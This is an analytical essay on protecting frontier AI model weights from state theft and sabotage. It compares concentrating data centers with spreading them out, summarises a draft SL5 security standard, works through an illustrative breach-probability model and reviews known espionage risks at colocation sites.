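*Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the frontier companies at roughly SL3. That seems high for protection against insiders, because SL3 is supposed to stop them and Anthropic excludes the best-placed insiders from the threats it aims to stop. But Anthropic allows only approved software on employees' devices, which is an SL4 measure.

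Progress toward SL5, the top security level, is slow compared with progress in AI. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security engineers from the labs, wants companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says AI could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had focused on measuring lost productivity and done less on physical security. The most valuable weights may therefore exist a year or more before any building that could protect them from a state determined to steal them.

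### The case for fewer sites

Each company that holds a copy of the weights adds staff, software and suppliers that the developer must trust. In February, Anthropic's main models ran on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as on its own service. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent as new compute comes online at providers with uneven security.

The strictest published standard strongly favors concentration. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the task force, assumes an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It would keep the weights in "enclaves", each inside a single building and on a network with no outside connection. A physical limit on outgoing data would stop a thief from removing the weights even if every other defense failed.

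That limit conflicts with training across several sites. A thief could copy the 4 terabytes of weights in a 2-trillion-parameter model within a few hours over the links that Google DeepMind used for its distributed training run. At 10 megabits per second, the theft would take about 37 days, which gives defenders time to notice, but that speed is far too slow for the usual exchanges between sites. Thiergart and colleagues propose moving larger transfers on encrypted physical media, and they acknowledge that distributed training may prove infeasible under their rules. This is a serious problem for jointly owned compute spread over several member states.

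Staff are easier to vet within one legal system. The draft standard has five tiers of screening and requires at least two people to be present in the most sensitive areas. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against a leading state and suggest that companies may need government help. The US government could probably give that help more easily for staff in Ohio than for staff in Johor, and it would not need another government's agreement on who may enter the building.

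The protection is mostly hypothetical so far. The Diffusion Rule, which never took effect, set security conditions for storing the weights of closed frontier models. It was the first American rule to control those weights, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*.

Onshoring is also a weak way to get these benefits. A mandate can move a data center from Norway to Ohio without reducing the number of copies, and the same four services could all run Anthropic's models from the United States. A developer that wanted fewer copies could reduce the number without a mandate, in any country with trustworthy staff.

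### The case against concentration

Putting sensitive material in one place can make a single intrusion much worse. In 2016 North Korean hackers broke into a consolidated South Korean military data center and took about 235 gigabytes of classified files, according to War on the Rocks.

Concentrating compute increases the potential gain from sabotage more than from theft. A saboteur gains ten times as much from stopping a site ten times as large, but a thief can get the same model weights from a small site as from a large one and will target whichever is worst defended. Theft becomes more rewarding if several developers keep their models in one place, as could happen at a shared national facility, because one intrusion might then yield all of them.

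Sites that share chips, software and suppliers also share their flaws. Nvidia's Blackwell chips in every country rely on a separate processor for some of their protections, and commercial chipmakers' security plans leave out physical attacks, as Thiergart and colleagues point out. Owners also have less time than they used to for fixing a flaw before someone uses it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it at 10 hours, down from 9.7 months in 2022. The usual remedy for shared flaws is variety. For links between buildings, the draft SL5 standard requires two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. A government that wrote one set of rules for all domestic sites could accidentally make them more alike.

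American data centers also buy much of their power equipment abroad. Long waits for transformers would delay recovery after sabotage, and equipment from a hostile country could arrive already compromised. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department drafted limits on Chinese equipment in American data centers, but that the Trump administration shelved them in early 2026 to avoid antagonizing Beijing. Locating data centers in the United States offers little protection against compromised equipment without a rule about the equipment itself.

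### Theft and disruption by the numbers

Suppose that each site has a 2% chance of a breach in a year, and that a breach lets the intruder either copy the weights or shut the site down. With one site, the expected number of breaches is 0.02. With ten sites of the same quality that fail independently, the expected number is 0.2, and the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

If each site independently has a 2% chance of being breached in a year, using ten sites instead of one makes theft of the weights about nine times as likely, because one breach is enough. A breach that shuts down one of the ten sites stops only a tenth of the work. Ten sites average 0.2 breaches a year, so if each shutdown lasts all year, the average loss is 2% of the year's capacity, the same as with one site, but losing all capacity at once becomes almost impossible.

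Sites that share software do not have independent risks. Suppose each of ten sites has a 1% risk from its own weaknesses and a 1% risk from a common flaw that opens all ten together.

| Illustrative case | Chance of theft | Average compute lost | Chance of losing all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Ten sites, independent | 18% | 2% | practically zero |
| Ten sites, half the risk shared | 10.5% | 2% | 1% |
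| Ten sites, all the risk shared | 2% | 2% | 2% |

When ten sites run identical software, the shared flaw lowers the chance of theft, because breaches that would have happened separately now happen together. It also removes much of the protection against disruption that comes from spreading out, since there is now a 1% chance that all ten sites stop at once.

All of this assumes that every site holds the weights and is equally well defended. A developer could run its unreleased model at three of the ten sites and use the others for older models or other work that does not need the newest weights. If the risks were independent, the chance of losing the new model would then be about 6%. A company with a fixed security budget might also defend one site much better than ten. But a single site would attract more effort from saboteurs. For theft, its yearly chance of a breach would have to rise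 from 2% to 18% to match the risk of ten independent sites.

The 2% rate is invented, and nobody has published a real one. The comparison between one site and ten depends much less on that rate than on how much the sites have in common.

### What is known about spying on data centers

The most direct assessment of American-run sites abroad is a September 2026 article by Shah, a former national security official at the Commerce Department, and Feldman. They worry about colocation, in which several companies rent space in one building. Colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centers and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. An American developer might be working inches from a Chinese company bound by Beijing's intelligence laws, and landlords rarely disclose their other tenants. Short-term contractors regularly swap equipment, giving spies opportunities to tamper with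 it. Shah and Feldman think this is possible anywhere but much easier overseas, where oversight is weaker.

The article explains how spying could happen but cites no theft of model weights from a shared data center. Its main precedent is a Chinese-owned facility on American soil, in Wyoming, which American officials closed in 2024 because they feared surveillance of a nearby nuclear missile base. Shah and Feldman also write that most data center construction is overseas, although most new AI compute is going to the United States. The largest training campuses, such as Colossus 2, are not ordinary colocation sites. The warning applies best to smaller rented halls in places like Singapore and Kuala Lumpur, where developers might put models to serve nearby users.

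The latest warning for people and companies inside the United States came in November 2026. The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) reports that American intelligence agencies warned that China is mobilizing its government, private firms and citizens to steal AI and chip technology through hacking and sexual entrapment. Both methods work against an employee in California whether the cluster is in Ohio or Abu Dhabi.

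The publicly known lapses at American labs fit that pattern. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI was into a messaging system, and the contractors who accessed Mythos Preview did so through a supplier. In March 2026 Anthropic also exposed information about the unreleased model and the source code of its programming tool through its own mistakes, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. None of these incidents depended on which country the chips were in. They are weak evidence of what a state could do, because a successful intelligence service would try to keep its thefts secret.

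Shah and Feldman recommend minimum standards for data centers that house sensitive AI work, covering building access, staff screening and checks on incoming hardware. They think Washington has fewer tools for enforcing such standards abroad. It can use export licenses, though, and Qatar has already accepted rules on physical and remote access in return for chips. Licenses could require other hosts to meet the same standards, including separate halls for frontier models, before the chips arrive.
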